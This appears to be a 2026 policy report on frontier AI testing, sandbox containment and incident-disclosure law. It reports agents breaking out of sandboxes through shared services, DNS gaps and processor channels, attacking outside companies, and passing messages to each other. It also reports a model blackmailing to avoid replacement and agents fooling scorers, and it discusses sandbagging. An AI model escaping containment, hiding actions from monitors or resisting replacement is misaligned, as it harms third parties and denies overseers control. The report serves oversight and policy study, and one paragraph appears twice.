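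Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − *a*) × *n* of the *n* runs are informative, so the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *a*) × *n*). Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. If half the runs are uninformative, 300 clean ones count as 150, and the limit rises from 1% to 2%. That increase would be manageable, but the true share may be higher, because Apollo could count only the cases in which the model put its suspicion into words. If a model recognises every test, *a* is 1 and no number of runs is enough to set a limit.

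By 2025 there was already good evidence that models can recognise tests and that this affects how they behave. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever made the model suspicious might also have made it behave well. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, working with Apollo and OpenAI, addressed this problem by intervening on the models' reasoning,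 and found that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, sometimes because it had spotted a mistake. If it attacked because it thought the targets were fake, the 29.2% overstates the danger. This is only partly reassuring, because models can mistake real environments for simulations. AISI warns that other models have done so and then taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI believes that the model in Irregular's test mistook the real website for part of the exercise.

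Testers can make a test realistic by giving the model a live internet connection, but this puts strangers at risk. A simulation avoids that risk, but the model may notice that the setting isn't real. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. OpenAI admits that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra did this covertly. Examining what models do in real work inside the company can partly address these problems, but requires much more access than outside testers have usually had.

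### Security theatre and the proposed remedies

For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed industry exercises and research papers. The purpose of red teaming was often vague, and they found little agreement about what a red team should test, with what resources, or what should happen afterwards. They argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They accepted that companies might still be doing useful work in private.

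The testing of Astra partly supports the charge. Apollo had three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI's launch announcement left out AISI's unfavourable findings, though the longer system card included them. But the tests of Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to conclude that the model had reached its Critical threshold, and the version it launched refused the more advanced hacking requests. The charge seems fairer when companies use red teaming as evidence of good behaviour than when they use it to measure ability.

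In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Later that year, US copyright officials declined to exempt such research from the law against bypassing digital locks. The agreements companies signed with evaluators in autumn 2026 cover invited testers, so someone who finds a flaw without an invitation still depends largely on the company's goodwill.

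The law only partly requires developers to fix the flaws that red teams find and to publish the findings. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, document it and reduce the risks, but not to publish everything the testers find. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither law sets a deadline for fixing a particular flaw.

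Apollo Research wants outsiders to get access to models much earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

The most ambitious remedy is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, preferred this to nothing, but he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent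 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and that whatever they had no time to read would go unreviewed.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities and seeing the model at several stages of training. That kind of access might have exposed the message boards in the spring. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether models have tried to do so in internal use.

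The rest of the assessors' access is narrower than Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

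Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet the pledge.

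By December 2026, Anthropic had begun to do what it promised and OpenAI had done part of it. Both schemes are voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms. The missing Slack access matters because the most puzzling decision before the Hugging Face attack was the one on 27 June to let the run continue, and the reasons for a decision like that are more likely to be in staff messages than in anything a model wrote.

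## How does sandboxing contain an agent, and why does it fail?

A red team that switches off a model's filters relies on the sandbox to keep the test from hurting anyone. The sandbox is a set of separate controls, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

### The layers

The first layer separates the agent's programs from the computer they run on, called the host. A *container*, the lighter method, gives a program its own files and settings but shares the core of the host's operating system. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, so a program that takes it over completely still controls only the imitation. Both methods depend on the separating software having no flaw the agent can find. According to OpenAI, on 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine that housed their sandbox. OpenAI had run each research task in its own container,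 and after 20 July it required small virtual machines for all of them.

The second layer limits which other machines the sandbox can contact. The safest rule blocks every connection except those on an approved list. This layer matters most when the first one has failed. On 9 July, one of the two agents tried to reach the internet from the machine it had taken over, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the package service its sandbox had permission to use. Network limits work only if no approved machine passes traffic on to somewhere else and nobody inside can rewrite the rules. The second condition failed on 19 July, when agents with stolen credentials created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research cloud to the internet.

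Credentials need limits too. An agent that has to download software should hold a password that permits only downloads and expires when the task ends. A hijacked password then gives little access, provided that services check permissions correctly and no more powerful password is within reach. Both conditions failed last summer, when Artifactory wrongly gave administrator rights to agents with an ordinary login and other agents found working Hugging Face tokens in public. A company can restrict only the credentials it issues, not those that strangers have left exposed. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies that use agents to list every credential each agent holds and replace any that reach beyond the environment it was built for.

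Agents in separate sandboxes usually share some services, such as a store of software packages, a cache of web pages or a directory of network addresses. Defenders can give each sandbox its own copy of a service, stop agents from writing to it, or do without it. If they leave it shared, they are assuming that it serves only its intended purpose.

Monitoring is a backup for when prevention fails, and it works only if the logs cover the right machines, agents can't alter them, and whoever reads an alert understands it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents in its internal coding tool, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The models under evaluation needed closer monitoring, because the company didn't yet know how they would behave. OpenAI has since been adding more sensors and tripwires, which are decoys that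 alert staff when something accesses them.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the run quickly from outside the sandbox. Lowenstein Sandler recommends testing the off switch rather than assuming it works, and the events of 20 September show why that advice is needed.

### The leak through a shared service

An agent with no direct internet connection may still have an indirect one. Suppose it can contact only a package server, which needs internet access to fetch new packages. If a flaw lets the agent choose what the server fetches, the agent can reach the internet through the server. The firewall allows the request because it comes from an approved machine, and no rule about the agent's own connections has been broken.

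Shared services also connect the agents to each other. If one agent can leave a file where another can read it, the two can communicate even if their sandboxes are otherwise sealed. The message boards of May and July worked this way. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI accepts that blocking direct access was not enough while its agents could reach and exploit such services.

If two layers each fail in 1% of attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attempts, or one in 10,000.

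Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats both, such as a flaw in a service they both depend on. This *common-cause failure* happens in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attempts. Each layer also fails for its own reasons in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of attempts, and those failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Both layers therefore fail together in 0.001081 of attempts, or about 0.11%, which is roughly eleven times the rate if all their failures were independent.

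| Layers | Joint failures per million attempts, all independent | Joint failures per million, a tenth from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness removes only 80 of the 1,081 failures. Keeping two layers and cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would be much better, leaving about 198 failures.

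In July the common cause was Artifactory. Breaking that one service weakened the network limits, the credential limits and the separation between agents.

The percentages here are invented, and the formula probably understates the risk. It treats failures as accidents, but an agent stuck on a task looks for weak points, tries again, and may pass on what it finds. If the layers share a fault, finding it would help the agent most.

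### Telling a model that it is offline

A common cause can also be a misunderstanding rather than software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes one between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Anthropic searched its old tests and found that Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations across six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were online.

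Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a made-up target company that shared its name with a real website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

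In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

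In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Telling a model that it has no internet access adds no protection, because it does not change the network. If the statement is false, it does harm by giving the model a reason to treat real companies as part of a simulation. A clear ban on internet use is more effective. It made GPT-6 Astra much less likely to attack outsiders in the AI Security Institute's simulations, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. But even at Astra's rate of 0.4% under the ban, 20,000 agents would produce about 80 attacks, and something other than the prompt would have to block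 them.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is a reasonable account of how the models got out, since they used an open network path and, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't have to break anything. It is generous to Opus 4.7, which carried on after working out where it was. Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, though that model had already broken in by then, and Anthropic concedes that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

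None of the usual safeguards caught any of this. Anthropic lists several that could have, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Meta disclosed its own case on 6 August, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* (2026) lists models from Google DeepMind among those behind the recent breaches. The article doesn't describe what happened at either company, so these cases add to the number of developers affected but provide little evidence about which layers failed.

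### Isolation and usefulness

Companies leave these openings because agents need outside resources for some tasks. Some of OpenAI's training tasks required web browsing and others required software packages, and a model that never uses either in training will be bad at using them. The openings also make tests more realistic.

Heidy Khlaaf, the former nuclear auditor, thinks the industry has set its standard far too low. She told Booth that a sandbox with access to a package service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants use a physical disconnection that engineers call an *air gap*. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

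Adler's objection is strongest against disconnecting everything. A company could air-gap only the machines that run its most dangerous tests, which is closer to what nuclear plants do. Even this would be a big undertaking for a test with tens of thousands of agents, and the agents could still reach anything else on their side of the gap, including each other.

The rebuilt Artifactory contained the agents for less than two days, which supports the OpenAI employee's doubt that patching could ever keep up. Patching can also fail because a fix has not been released. When OpenAI later attacked its own defences, it found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training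 after security overhaul* (2026).

This is a good argument against relying on patches, but it doesn't show that containment is hopeless. Removing Artifactory, as OpenAI did after the attack, closed off every flaw in it, known or unknown. Lowyat.NET also reports an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's view that sandboxing is harder than outsiders assume, but tractable.

Peter Wildeford's view, that companies should strengthen containment and still prepare for the best practices to fall short, is the easiest to defend on the evidence since July. It leaves open how much usefulness a company should give up. Before the attack, OpenAI treated internet access as necessary for many research tasks. By October it was saying that neither training nor "most evaluation" needed the live internet, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported. OpenAI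 says that its stricter standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has been able to bear restrictions that looked prohibitive in June. This kind of isolation covers only development, because the agents OpenAI sells to browse real websites for users eventually have to go online.

### The redesign and the escape of 20 September

In the August report, OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes take over a sandbox, a service or a whole cluster of machines, and describes a new architecture meant to leave them with "minimal, if any, paths outward". High-risk programs must run in virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled cache where a task needs one. Two independent sets of network controls surround them, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI also set out to isolate, restrict or replace the remaining shared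 services, and to build a tool that can halt any category of test across the company.

For training, it built an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages where agents can practise searching and browsing without visiting real sites.

On 20 September a model in training got out of its sandbox. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the controls blocked it. It then found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

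DNS is a shared service that is easy to overlook because almost everything on a network uses it. The August design included two independent sets of network controls, so one gap should not have been enough to defeat it. Either the second set did not yet cover this run, or both sets had the same gap.

Monitoring did much better. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), it flagged the breach within 15 minutes, compared with 11 days in July. The Straits Times reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and continued for more than two hours (two and a half, according to Forkast) until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was meant to prevent such a delay. Perhaps the reviewer thought the automatic stop had already worked.

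OpenAI says its safety case for this run relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the run continued because detection alone did not stop it. OpenAI also says that the training process correctly penalised the agent. That should discourage the behaviour over time, but it did not prevent this instance.

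Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. That is correct, though 20 odd queries to a chatbot are much less serious than a break-in at another company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume training.

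### Does the new design hold?

OpenAI paused frontier training, closed the gap and had teams of its most capable hacking agents work on the defences. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, and described the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026).

The agents broke out of hardened virtual machines and found previously unknown software flaws. They also found a way to pass messages through the processor between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, which makes the hardware another shared service. OpenAI says it fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs. According to Engadget, the company's response to the messages included extra monitoring for signs of collaboration. Sandboxing therefore now depends partly on monitoring.

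ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would catch, and OpenAI's own post includes the heading "Finding novel paths to the internet". If such routes remain, the design relies on someone stopping the run in time, the step that failed in September.

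By December, the evidence that the design works came mainly from OpenAI. The outside researchers who attacked its monitoring had finished in August, before the offline world failed. Too little time had also passed to test the design well. A clean record from 1 October to 1 December would cover only 61 days. The September escape came 62 days after OpenAI's first emergency measures in July, even with some of its research paused during that period.

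Red-teaming with today's models is also limited, because it shows only what those models can find, while the sandbox has to contain whatever model the next training run produces. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences and made these attacks part of the safety cases that decide whether training can go ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), it admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in ability adds complexity. The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

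## What must a developer disclose after an incident, to whom and how fast?

Most of the evidence that OpenAI's new sandboxes work comes from OpenAI, which also decided what to tell the public about the July attack and when. A disclosure duty takes some of those decisions away from the developer. Lawmakers writing one have to decide which events count, who must report them, to whom, by when and in how much detail. They also have to decide what the public gets to see, how to protect whoever makes the report, and what the penalty is for not reporting.

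One weak part can make a disclosure rule ineffective. A 24-hour deadline does little if almost no incidents trigger it, and a broad definition of an incident does little if companies face only small penalties for ignoring it.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York rewrote its act to follow California's closely (New York Legislature, *A. 9449*), so the two laws share most of their wording.

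The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how developers of these models can comply, and OpenAI signed it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
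|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Who reports | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models |
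| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm; the Code adds 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
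| Detail | Date, why it qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use | The same | Under the Code: chain of events, harm, response and root cause, with later updates |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Protection | Exemption from public-records requests; whistleblower rules | Exemption from public-records requests | Confidentiality rules; EU whistleblower law |
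| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In New York, the urgent 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable public authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

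New York's deadline is shorter than California's and starts sooner. In California, a developer has 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident, so it can investigate for a while before deciding that it has discovered one. In New York, a developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

The state penalties are weak. Both states can fine only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under these acts if it doesn't. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company either state can fine.

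California gives employees who speak up more protection than New York does. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing these risks if they report concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. New York's rewritten text has no such section. An on-call engineer like those who handled the 27 June alert may not count as covered staff in California, but the state's general whistleblower law would still apply.

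None of the three sets of incident rules requires a developer to tell the victim.

### Do the state laws cover only catastrophes?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Booth reported that the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The statutes are more complicated than that. They list four kinds of incident, each with its own test:

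| Kind of incident | Harm required | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation | One death or bodily injury | No: nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | No: far too little harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury | No: control was arguably lost, but nobody was hurt |
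| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

So the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for actual harm apply to only one of the four. If an agent escaped its developer's control and injured a single hospital patient, the developer would have to report it.

Only the deception clause could have covered the July attack. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions to fool the automated scorer, but the scorer is not obviously a control or a monitor. They also got around real controls when they broke through Artifactory by exploiting a software flaw, which is not clearly deception.

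The clause also excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exception probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on set targets, not attempts to trick OpenAI. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply here too, but to harm that could happen later. Hundreds of agents attacking a company together, with no person directing them, is decent evidence of increased risk.

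A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report, but the company would have had a respectable argument for staying silent. So Booth describes the tests wrongly, but he is close to right that the law did not compel OpenAI to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told him that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported", which also seems fair.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version lawmakers passed, before lobbying changed it, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. That version covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. The attack involved both. The event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm, which Sidhu and colleagues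 put at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Bores is probably right, but OpenAI could have disputed that the attack suggested the model could cause harm on that scale.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not apply, because a hacking test is not the kind of high-risk system it covers. The Code of Practice allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the AI Act excludes research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market, and the research model behind about 95% of the agents was never meant to be put on the market. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling. OpenAI could therefore have owed the AI Office a report about those agents only, and only if the harm to Hugging Face was serious enough.

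### When the clock would have run out

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and so beat every deadline counted from that discovery. A duty could have made more difference if it had applied to what OpenAI found earlier. The dates below assume that each discovery was reportable:

| What OpenAI discovered | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
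| 27 June: agents are using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: Artifactory has an administrator account that no employee created | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the agents have Hugging Face credentials | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Under a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have heard about the first discovery eleven days before the break-in began on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have expired the day after the break-in began.

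A report on 30 June would not have stopped the test by itself, since California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives but has no power under SB 53 to halt a test. The report might still have helped, because someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the incident to an outsider while the run was still going. The leaders of the incident response apparently didn't know on 5 July what responders had worked out on 27 June, and they would have learned it if they had had to approve a report.

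### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

The delay has two parts, and a reporting deadline affects only the second. How long each part lasted depends on when in August OpenAI found out:

| If OpenAI learned on | Days before it knew | Days before it told the government | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
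|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 44 | 40 | 4 August | 16 August |
| 31 August | 74 | 10 | 3 September | 15 September |

A 72-hour duty would have brought the disclosure forward by 7 to 37 days. A 15-day duty might not have helped, since OpenAI may have met that deadline anyway. Even under the 72-hour duty, the government would have waited at least 47 days, because more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. Only better monitoring or an earlier search of old logs could have shortened that part.

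The existing laws would probably not have applied anyway. Opening files does not in itself deceive the developer, and the two state clauses on weights and loss of control require a death or an injury. If the laws had applied, the reports would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and no clause would have required them to pass the reports on to the Australian government. Australia's privacy law makes the organisation that holds the records responsible for reporting a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

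This gap matters more for break-ins by AI agents than for those by ordinary hackers. An AI developer can find a break-in in its own logs and knows whose agent was responsible, whereas nobody expects a criminal to report one. Victims may depend on the developer to tell them, as those that Anthropic contacted in July did. A duty to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery would have helped Medicare more than any of the three laws. It would also be fairly easy to draft, because it requires no judgement about catastrophic risk.

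### What aviation and cybersecurity do

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

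The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it removes the names. A pilot who files within ten days normally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Denmark provides unusually clear evidence that this kind of protection increases reporting. Its air traffic controllers used to risk punishment and press coverage when they reported their own mistakes. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and largely free of penalties, and the number rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year, according to the Danish air traffic service. Controllers are very unlikely to have become that much more careless in a year. However, the figures don't show that protection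 prevents crashes. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better engines, cockpit warnings and training all contributed.

AI developers have already had a case similar to United's. Anthropic searched its old tests only after OpenAI's announcement, and might have looked sooner if OpenAI had shared what it knew in June. But the AI Security Institute's exercise in late July showed that a warning doesn't always work.

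The anonymity that the aviation model provides is harder to preserve in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so removing a name from a report conceals who wrote it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone could have identified the company in an anonymised account of the July attack. The yearly summaries that California and New York have promised will either reveal which developers were involved or contain very little information.

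Aviation also separates finding the cause from assigning blame. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of listed events, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt. The board can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. By the board's own count, the bodies it advises have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

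AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The outside investigators of the July attack worked from questions agreed with OpenAI, and those questions left out the decision of 27 June. An NTSB for AI could have asked about it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in Congress plans to assess the causes of AI incidents. The caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence rather than a power to demand logs.

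Cybersecurity rules put more emphasis on speed. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. This staged approach suits AI incidents. OpenAI, for example, needed weeks to understand what had happened but could have sent a two-sentence warning on the first day.

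Some evidence suggests that breach laws reduce harm. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied American states as they adopted laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches. In a 2011 paper, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. The effect was modest, and it came from telling the people affected, which the AI laws don't require.

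### Objections to a stricter duty

Regulators could receive more reports than they can handle. Soon after the GDPR took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents could file far more reports than that if it had to report every blocked attempt to reach the internet. A law could instead require prompt reports when an agent gets into a system it has no permission to enter, and only quarterly totals for failed attempts. California and New York already ask large developers for summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so developers could include the totals in those.

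Disclosure can also help attackers. A public report at the end of June explaining how agents had taken over Artifactory would have shown others how to do the same to another company's server. Developers therefore have good reason to delay publishing technical details until a fix exists, which is already normal practice in software security. That risk is a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator or a victim in confidence. Confidential reports would make the regulator's files a target, and California's law requires strict limits on who can see reports about internal use.

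Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report, in case it could be used in a lawsuit. A strict disclosure duty could make this worse if companies respond by writing less down. The Danish figures suggest that protecting the report, without excusing the conduct it describes, could help.

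A strict disclosure duty could make this worse if companies respond by writing less down. The Danish figures suggest that protecting incident reports would help, and companies could still be held responsible for the conduct they report.

A related complaint is that reports could be self-incriminating, since Bores openly called the July attack a crime. In the United States, the constitutional right to silence belongs to people, not companies, so OpenAI could not refuse to report on that ground, though an individual engineer might refuse to answer questions. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a model for a compromise. It requires reports within 72 hours but bars their use as evidence in court, and regulators cannot base enforcement on them alone. Its detailed rules were still unfinished at the end of 2025, so there is little evidence of how well this works.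 SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't stop the attorney general from using them to sue over violations.

### What research on AI incidents found in 2026

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used automated text analysis to compare 480 publicly known AI incidents with EU and other rules. They found no sign of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the cases to which they thought Article 73 was relevant. This is weak evidence that developers failed to comply, because the incidents go back to 2020, four years before the EU adopted the act, and a confidential report would not appear in the press.

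The study's finding about detection is more useful. Organisations' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%), while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. The true share is probably higher, because incidents that companies catch and fix quietly rarely become public. Still, a deadline that starts at discovery has little effect on a company that doesn't look for incidents. The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected cases complied at least partly with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of that gap results from the study's method, since the researchers judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light.

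Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also ask when one incident ends and the next begins, a question no law has settled. If OpenAI's message boards of May, June and July were a single incident, the reporting deadline ran from May, but if they were separate incidents, each of the early ones might have looked too small to report.

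Incident counts are also a poor measure of risk unless people know how much the systems are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports, held 75 incidents involving them over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. California requires companies testing these cars to report both collisions and miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile.

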